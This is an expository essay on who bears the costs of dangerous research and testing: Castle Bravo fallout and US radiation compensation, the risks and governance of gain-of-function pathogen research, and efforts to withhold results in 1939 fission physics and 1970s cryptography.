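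The task force that ran the test knew how to reduce such fallout. It fired four of the series' six bombs from barges, partly for this purpose. Dropping Bravo from an aircraft would have greatly reduced fallout, but the experiment needed instruments on land, and the planners prioritized the data. They also feared an accident on take-off from Hawaii. They left the islanders in place because a test in 1952 had produced little local fallout. In Shavell's model of care, the task force would have borne the burden of the precaution, while the islanders would have received much of the benefit.

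Fallout reached the islands within hours. The Americans evacuated 28 American servicemen and 236 islanders, but did not reach Rongelap until two days after the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses.

The Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard, was 14 miles outside the official Danger Area, which existed to keep foreign observers away and had little to do with radiation. The task force searched the sector where it expected fallout, but its planes and radar did not detect the boat. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens; the AEC's limit for its own staff was 3.9. Crewman Aikichi Kuboyama died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have aggravated. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

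American officials blamed a shift in the wind, but Kunkle and Ristvet reject that explanation. The officials also refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked. When Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least to secure precautions and compensation, the United States replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. Kunkle and Ristvet are sceptical of some claims about thyroid disease, but they have no doubt that the people of Rongelap, especially the children, suffered medically.

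The Rongelap people went home in 1957 to an atoll that was still seriously contaminated. They received no compensation until the mid-1960s, and more than 300 of them left again in 1985. In the 1980s the United States put $150 million into a trust fund for the Marshall Islands as a final settlement. A claims tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid. The settlement worked like a liability cap, except that the United States could easily have afforded more.

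### The Atomic Energy Commission as tester and judge

Congress had made the AEC responsible both for developing nuclear weapons and for protecting the public from their radiation. An AEC scientist who found that fallout was dangerous was therefore producing evidence against the agency's most important programme.

During the 1954 tests, the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory monitored 71 islands and atolls from the air, but the agency and its allies in government controlled what outsiders learned. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the public that the Lucky Dragon had been inside the Danger Area. When AEC doctors warned that some of the crew might not recover, officials shared the report with Congress's atomic energy committee but asked it to keep quiet. Government doctors also studied the exposed islanders without their informed consent, according to the Nuclear Museum, and staff were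 under a directive to discuss the project only with people who had a "need to know".

Some of this secrecy protected weapon designs, but outsiders could not tell which part did. The AEC could also decide who would bear the harm. Willard Libby, a chemist who led its research on worldwide fallout, argued that exploding bombs over reefs might be better for the world, because the coral would bring more radioactive material down nearby. Libby later became a commissioner, and in 1956 he had sand loaded onto the test barges for the same purpose. The sand made no perceptible difference, but if it had worked, it would have shifted harm from the rest of the world to the Marshall Islands.

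In 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council, separate from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to advise on exposure limits. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 but gave its regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no authority over weapon tests.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

Most fallout rose into the stratosphere and came down thinly over much of the world rather than on a few identifiable islands, so no individual could see or prove any injury. One component, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's bones and teeth.

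Baby teeth suited independent researchers well because they preserve a record of the strontium a child took in around the time of birth, fall out anyway, and can be collected without government permission. In 1958 scientists, doctors and dentists in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking families to send in teeth, and they eventually collected about 300,000. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in the journal Science in 1961. The survey later found about 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950.

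The survey measured exposure and could not show that any particular child would fall ill. But parents no longer had to rely on the AEC to know that material from the tests was in their children's bodies. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the 1963 treaty, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened governments into negotiating. Ploughshares' *Sixty Years Under the Shadow of Castle Bravo* quotes a speech in which Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms-control official, named both factors.

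### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits underground explosions if they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests mainly because governments could not agree on how to detect cheating. Explosions in the air leave debris that other countries can collect, but seismologists of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as potential spies, would accept no more than three. Weapon designers on both sides also wanted to keep testing.

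The treaty dealt with contamination but left the arms race largely alone. Governments could keep improving their weapons if they paid for tunnels and shafts that contained most of the debris. About three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. Allowing underground tests made the treaty much easier to accept than a complete ban, but the treaty did little to reduce the harm the weapons would do if used as intended.

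Fallout declined quickly. Wiescher and Langanke note that the tests had doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s, and it then fell as living things absorbed it. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, about 5% of the natural dose, and has since dropped to about 0.005 millisieverts. Some fallout continued after the treaty because some underground tests leaked, and because France and China, which had not signed it, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

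### How many people fallout has killed

Researchers cannot count deaths from fallout directly, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other, so they multiply the total dose by an assumed risk. In 1993 a United Nations scientific committee estimated that atmospheric tests would give the world's population a total dose of about 30 million person-sieverts, about 7 million of it by 2200. (One person-sievert is one sievert to one person, or a thousandth of a sievert to each of a thousand people.) If each sievert carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer, as is commonly assumed, the tests would cause 350,000 deaths by 2200 and 1.5 million in all. The later deaths would be spread over thousands of years because carbon-14 decays slowly.

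In 1991, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published higher estimates of 430,000 deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. Both calculations rely on the same disputed model of low-dose harm that underlies the ALARA principle for reactors. If very small doses are harmless, the true number is far lower. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose risk estimates many governments use, advises against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses across huge populations. A few hundred thousand deaths by 2200 is a reasonable central estimate, but it is very uncertain, and health statistics could not confirm it.

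The evidence is stronger for heavily exposed groups. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout might account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. The estimated share was 55% among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Nearly 1,200 Americans living downwind of the Nevada test site first sought compensation by suing the government. In 1984 a federal judge ruled in favour of ten of the first 24 victims. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because American law bars claims over officials' policy choices, even negligent ones. The government was therefore not liable, although it had the money to pay.

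Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA). Claimants need to show only that they were in a listed place for long enough and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused it. The table gives the current terms from the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*.

| Who is covered | Main condition besides a listed disease | Payment |
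|---|---|---|
| "Downwinders" of tests in the United States | Usually one year in an affected area between 1951 and 1962, or from 1944 in New Mexico | $100,000 |
| Participants in American atmospheric tests | Presence at the site before 1963 | $100,000, less veterans' payments for the same illness |
| Uranium workers | Usually one year of work between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 |
| Residents, workers and pupils near waste from the wartime bomb project | Two years in a listed area after January 1, 1949 | $50,000 or unreimbursed medical costs, whichever is greater; $25,000 to survivors |

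RECA lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. The law passed the Senate 51 to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). It added the waste category and extended downwinder coverage to all of Idaho, Utah and New Mexico. Downwinders who already received the previous payment of $50,000 get nothing more (New Mexico Political Report, 2026, *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation*).

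The first nuclear test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, so downwinders there waited more than 80 years for their first payments. Many potential claimants died in the meantime, and others did not know they had been exposed. East Idaho News' *After long fight, Idaho Downwinders stricken by cancer can get compensation* (2026) reports that Mary Alice Glen of Boise, Idaho, who had breast cancer in 1996 and lost her mother to ovarian cancer, learned only in 2025 that her family had lived in the path of the fallout.

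By November 17, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) had received over 67,000 claims under the renewed law, approved over 14,000, and awarded more than $1 billion. In KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026), the campaigner Tina Cordova says $5 billion is available. At the average award so far, approving every claim already filed would cost about $4.8 billion, and people can apply until the end of 2027.

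Whether $100,000 is enough depends on how likely it is that fallout caused the illness. American transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million. By that standard, $100,000 is roughly right for a fatal cancer if there is a 1% chance that fallout caused it, but far too little for someone exposed as heavily as the people of Rongelap. Either way, taxpayers are paying decades after the tests, so the money gave the officials who planned the tests no reason to take more care.

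The people of Rongelap cannot claim compensation as downwinders, because that category covers only tests within the United States. A House bill introduced in August 2026 by James Moylan, Guam's delegate, would add other exposed communities, raise the maximum payment to $150,000 and extend the programme by 15 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

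## Laboratory research on pandemic pathogens

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new property or enhance an existing one. Most of this research endangers nobody, but the disputed kind makes a virus or bacterium spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines and drugs, usually in the hope of learning which natural strains to watch for. Such work requires a well-equipped laboratory, a grant and a few skilled people, whereas a nuclear test required a government and thousands of staff. Yet a bad pandemic could kill far more people than the highest estimate of deaths from the fallout of all atmospheric nuclear tests.

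Research on pandemic pathogens can lead to accidental or deliberate outbreaks. An altered virus may infect a laboratory worker, who then spreads it outside the laboratory. If the experiment works, the scientist will normally publish the method, which could help an attacker make the same virus.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. That year two groups altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier, announcing his group's result at a conference, called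 the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The groups had submitted papers to Science and Nature, whose editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, to review them. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse. The board, which had no legal power over publication, first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it voted unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), and both appeared in full.

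The board came in too late to do much, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described the result to a hall full of people. Other journals provided little protection either. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals that found none that reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year. After that, American policy concentrated on the decision to fund an experiment, when refusing it still prevents both kinds of harm.

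### The arithmetic of an escape

The expected number of deaths from a year's work in one laboratory is the product of three factors:

*chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic*

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk that a laboratory working with a deadly, easily transmitted flu virus would start a pandemic. American laboratories licensed to handle especially dangerous pathogens had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the chance that one infection starts a global outbreak, they took a range of 5% to 60% from several models. Each laboratory would therefore have about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting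 a pandemic.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die, or roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion people in a world of 7 billion. (Their article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure doesn't follow from their inputs.) They multiplied all their estimates together to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Much of that range comes from the fatality rate, which nobody can know in advance.

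Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3%. Laboratories doing this work would start pandemics just as often if there were about 33 of them, using the top of the Lipsitch and Inglesby range, or more than 300, using the bottom.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures describe an average laboratory and do not reflect the precautions in Rotterdam. Staff there handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals, and receive a vaccine matched to the virus. Because none of the four American infections involved a virus, Fouchier started from a rate of less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. He reduced it tenfold for the facility, then further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of spread by 100 because treated workers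 would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker | At least 0.2% per laboratory-year | Less than once in a million years for a laboratory with 10 workers |
| Wide spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both together | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | Less than once in 33 billion years |
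| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion, from their inputs | No figure, but considers this range unrealistic |

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that Fouchier had no data for the factor of 10 or for the quarantine factor of 100. They estimated that vaccination and drugs would reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also corrected the statistics. If an event has not occurred in *n* years of observation, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per year. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the absence of viral infections would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.15% per year, close to the original 0.2%.

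The weakest point in Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years is that it multiplies the safeguards' probabilities of failure as if they were independent. A single mistake, such as mislabelling a tube, can defeat all the safeguards. In three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they mistakenly believed it was harmless. The workers who received it had no reason to take special precautions.

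Fouchier's stronger arguments are that good laboratories are safer than average and that a virus adapted to ferrets may spread poorly in people. But the second also weakens the case for the research, because if spread among ferrets is weak evidence of spread among people, it is also weak evidence of which natural strains threaten people.

### What the accident record contains

Besides the American cases, Lipsitch and Inglesby list accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. In 2014 American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria as inactivated samples, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union came from a weapons facility. Some researchers attribute the 1977 Russian flu to a laboratory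 accident. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that containment was limited then.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a live-animal market and a leading institute that studied and engineered related coronaviruses. Many virologists favour an animal origin, but Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way. Nobody has shown that an enhanced virus ever escaped from a laboratory and started an outbreak, but laboratory infections and mix-ups have happened often enough that a yearly risk of zero is not believable.

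The clearest example of who pays for a laboratory escape involves an animal disease. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, England, through badly maintained drains. Farquhar and colleagues report that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not prove that any specific party had been negligent. The government paid for slaughtering livestock, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food.

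Better accident data would help. The current reporting rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In a draft open for comment until October 19, NIH (2026) proposed requiring the institutions it funds to report possible laboratory infections and all incidents at the two highest containment levels, including those with natural pathogens. But calculating an accident rate also requires a count of the laboratories or hours at risk, and the number of BSL-3 laboratory-years was not public when Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote.

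### What the Gryphon study could measure

The American government commissioned its own risk-benefit study from the company Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, by the study's leader (Casagrande, 2016), describes an eight-month project on flu and coronaviruses. The project assessed accidents quantitatively, theft and attack partly quantitatively, and benefits separately.

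Gryphon's study mainly measured how much riskier an altered strain is than its natural counterpart. That comparison helps a laboratory choose between strains, but it isn't enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for the work at all, since ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Gaps in the accident data made estimates of absolute risk much harder to defend. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) note in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* that Gryphon did not fully support the absolute estimate it presented.

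Gryphon concluded that deliberate misuse was at least as dangerous as accidents, but it did not quantify the risk from published information, and it described the benefits only in words. The government therefore had a rough number for one part of the harm and no estimate of the benefits to compare it with.

### A price on dangerous experiments

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way around this problem. An independent party would estimate the expected damage from a dangerous project, and the project's budget would have to include that sum. Nobody would need to put a monetary value on the benefits, because grant reviewers already compare projects whose benefits are vague. They would judge each project's merit against its full cost to society. The government would also increase total research funding, so that money would shift from riskier projects to safer ones without shrinking science as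 a whole.

The first version relies on strict liability and compulsory insurance. A legislature would specify which losses count, such as illness but perhaps not lost tourism. Many universities insure themselves, which works for small accidents but leaves them unable to pay for a catastrophe. They would have to buy outside cover, and the insurer would have a commercial reason to estimate the risk correctly and reward precautions. Each laboratory would still pay the first part of any loss, so that insurance didn't make it careless. Because no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, the law would cap liability, and regulators would remain responsible for the worst cases.

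In the second version, a public body commissions the risk assessment and assigns a monetary value to the expected deaths. The laboratory pays that amount to a central authority, most naturally the agencies that would have to handle a pandemic. This version needs no insurers or lawsuits. It can also cover the harm done if the research succeeds and someone uses the published results in an attack, because the laboratory pays in advance, whether or not anyone could later trace the attack to its paper.

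Suppose a laboratory requests $1 million for a year of work on a transmissible flu virus. An assessor estimates a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills 17 million people, and values each life at $1 million, a deliberately low figure. The expected damage is $17 million, so reviewers would treat the grant as costing $18 million. If a weakened strain would reduce the chance to one in 100 million, the added cost would fall to $170,000, and the laboratory would have a strong reason to use it.

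The charge depends heavily on whose probability the assessor believes:

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Charge on the $1 million grant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby) | $1.7 billion |
| 1 in 1 million (the example) | $17 million |
| 1 in 33 billion (Fouchier's upper limit) | About $500 |

Under the insurance version, if the law capped liability at $16.3 billion, as it does for American reactor accidents, a fair premium in the same example would be about $16,300, or 0.1% of the expected damage. Insurance could work well for accidents on the scale of Pirbright, but for pandemics only the central charge comes close to making the laboratory pay for the risk.

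### Objections to the price

Insurers have little data and would serve a tiny market, so building a risk model might cost more than the business is worth. Farquhar and colleagues respond that insurers already price terrorism and pandemics, and that governments could subsidise the models. Subsidies might create a market, but they wouldn't make the estimates reliable. Setting the central charge would require the same missing data, and its assessors would face political pressure without risking any money of their own. Even so, a published estimate is easier to criticise than a reviewer's private hunch, because critics can see which number they disagree with.

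Pricing could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if reports raised their premiums. The proposal would address this by forbidding such increases or by leaving recent accidents out of the central assessment. But under either solution, a laboratory with a bad record would pay no more than a careful one. Another suggestion, setting one charge for each category of experiment to save paperwork, has the same drawback. A flat charge affects which experiments scientists choose, but not how carefully they carry them out.

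Research can benefit outsiders as well as harm them, so charging for harm alone could stop valuable work. Scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus later argued that their work had helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. Charging for harm is less of a problem with public grants, because reviewers already consider the benefits to society and the charge would account for the harms they neglect. Private companies have no such reviewers, so the charge could still stop valuable research there.

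Researchers disagree about how large the benefits are. CDC experts have used mutations from the ferret experiments to judge which natural strains are most threatening. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody has shown that this improves the judgments. One mutation associated with danger appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but did not make it deadlier or more contagious. Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that the benefits should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer flu research, which may also bring unexpected discoveries.

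Research might also move to countries that don't charge for it, and a virus that escapes there could still spread to countries that do. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance. That would influence academics, who need to publish, but not secret programmes or companies that don't. Funders also have some influence abroad. The United States helped to fund Fouchier's work, and American inspectors visited the Rotterdam laboratory every three years.

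### American policy since 2014

The United States has relied on reviews and bans instead of prices. In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause allowed exceptions for urgent health or security needs and was to last until the government had a new policy.

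The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review process. Officials above the funding agency judged each proposal by eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer method would work. The resulting pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, so that scientists would not create a danger unlikely to arise otherwise.

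Epstein counts only four projects that went through this process in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded one without its enhanced-pathogen work, and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, or several may have worked at the same institution. But researchers and funding agencies decided which proposals to send for review, and neither would have borne much of the harm from an escape.

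A replacement policy from May 2024 covered a wider range of pathogens and ended an exemption for vaccine development and disease surveillance. It also dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible future threat, which Epstein considers the most important criterion. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered another new policy.

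The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It defines this as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Work that might meet this definition can be funded only after a single federal review body has recommended it. The policy also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern.

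Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty gives laboratories a financial reason to look for risks to outsiders, but it does not compensate victims.

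Supporters and critics disagree about how much the ban will stop. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and believes it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could obstruct preparations for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Scientists who cannot tell which experiments are banned, and who could lose five years of funding for a violation, may avoid useful work that the policy allows.

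Under the policy, the review body was to be created by October 2026, and funding agencies were to issue guidance by November. Until both are in place, the 2025 suspension continues, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

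Privately funded research remains largely outside these rules. A university that accepts federal life-science money must report dangerous experiments that others pay for, but the government only encourages a company without such money to follow similar procedures. Extending the ban to everyone would require further legislation. The policy also permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A White House office will monitor how artificial intelligence changes such work. For now, the funding rules apply once a scientist proposes to build the agent, and others may be able to copy the design by then.

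## Withholding results in nuclear physics and cryptography

American officials asked journals to omit details of the altered H5N1 viruses only after one of the scientists had described the result at a conference. Physicists and cryptographers have tried to act earlier, by not publishing findings at all. This is hard to arrange because withholding a finding, like safety work, mostly benefits strangers, while the discoverer loses credit and perhaps funding.

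### The failed agreement of 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If the split released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic.

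Szilard was in New York when the news of fission arrived, and he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, and told him that a cable might follow if the New York scientists agreed to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments without mentioning secrecy. In March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

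The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to Physical Review the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the editor to delay printing. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, so Szilard thought it was still worth keeping secret.

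His plan was meant to protect the discoverers' credit. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would establish who had been first but delay printing until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed to take part, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

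Joliot's group refused in early April. It had several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.
- If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- They expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
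- They had seen a press report that the Washington group had already announced the discovery.

The press report was wrong. The Washington group had seen a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Joliot might have answered differently if Fermi or Bohr had written to him to explain this. He was also right that the atomic bomb physicists then imagined, made of tons of natural uranium, would not work.

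One refusal was enough to break the agreement, because withholding a result protects the public only if everyone who discovers it withholds it. Once Joliot's group decided to publish, the others would have lost credit by staying silent without keeping the neutron count secret, so the Columbia group released its papers. On April 22 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The news prompted scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the war office, and both Germany and Britain began official research.

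### Breit's committee and the graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The American government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. He also proposed a fund to pay young physicists who gave up publications, because he thought nobody should ask them for such a sacrifice without compensation. The fund would have shifted part of the burden of silence from the discoverer to the public that benefited.

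Persuading physicists one at a time to withhold results did not stop every sensitive paper. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could fission, now known as plutonium. He agreed to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

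The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organise a general system. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under this system, editors would send papers on fission to the committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit.

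Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. It succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because it worked through editors, who handled nearly all the important papers and could hold one back even if its author thought it harmless. Germany had also just defeated France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy now felt they were nearly at war. The discoverers of plutonium sent their results to the Physical Review after December 1940, but according to a 2021 book review in Inference, the details were not published until after the war.

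Before the committee existed, physicists may have kept one especially valuable measurement from Germany. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper but complied when George Pegram, the senior administrator of the Columbia group, made the same request.

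German physicists measured the same quantity later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Their project turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Secrecy probably slowed German reactor work, but the evidence that it prevented a German bomb is weak. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle pointed out in 1941 that impurities such as boron could make graphite look unsuitable, but the army's weapons office thought purer graphite would cost too much and stayed with heavy water. Had an American journal published the correct figure, the office might still have rejected graphite as too expensive. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed large reactors to make plutonium and a plant to extract it to build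 a bomb, and it never attempted an industrial effort on that scale.

Withholding results also had drawbacks. British researchers, who did not have the American figure either, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. When well-known American physicists stopped appearing in the journals, Soviet scientists inferred that the United States had begun a secret nuclear project.

### The National Security Agency and public cryptography

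Fission research threatened the public mainly by helping weapon makers. Encryption research also gives the public a way to protect itself, by scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the mid-1970s, however, governments were almost the only customers for encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to keep advanced methods out of foreign hands.

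In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening to everything they send. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on an internal NSA history, reports that the agency regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who did not mention the agency in his letter, warned the engineering society that published such papers that it might be breaking the law on arms exports.

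Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman therefore presented two students' papers at a conference that October while the students stood beside him on stage. He had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Secretive agencies have trouble asking outsiders for restraint because a list of forbidden topics would reveal what they consider important.

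Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became the NSA's director in the same month as the letter. He first sought a law like the one that restricts atomic secrets, but Congress was unwilling to pass one, and the constitutional protection of free speech would have made it hard to enforce. Inman then arranged a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA for review before publication. The system lasted about ten years and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

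Withholding could not have contained the main ideas behind RSA, an encryption method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scientific American described the method in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report.

Inman later concluded that the fears had been exaggerated. Foreign governments adopted the new methods, which the NSA had expected to make their messages unreadable, much more slowly than the agency had predicted. Inman recalled that strong encryption was available but there was no demand for it. Hellman adds that people who did use it often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

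But the NSA may have caused part of the slow uptake itself. The agency reviewed grant applications and influenced the national standards that companies followed. When IBM designed a standard cipher for banks and businesses, the NSA pressed for a shorter key, and they compromised on 56 bits instead of 64. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try. The shorter key made foreign users easier to spy on, but it also left American banks and their customers less protected.

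Publication helped those customers. By 2014 RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic, including that of people who had never heard of the dispute. If the NSA had kept such methods for governments, everyone else would have entered the computer age with much weaker protection. Inman came to share this view after thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, and said that if he were in the same position again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

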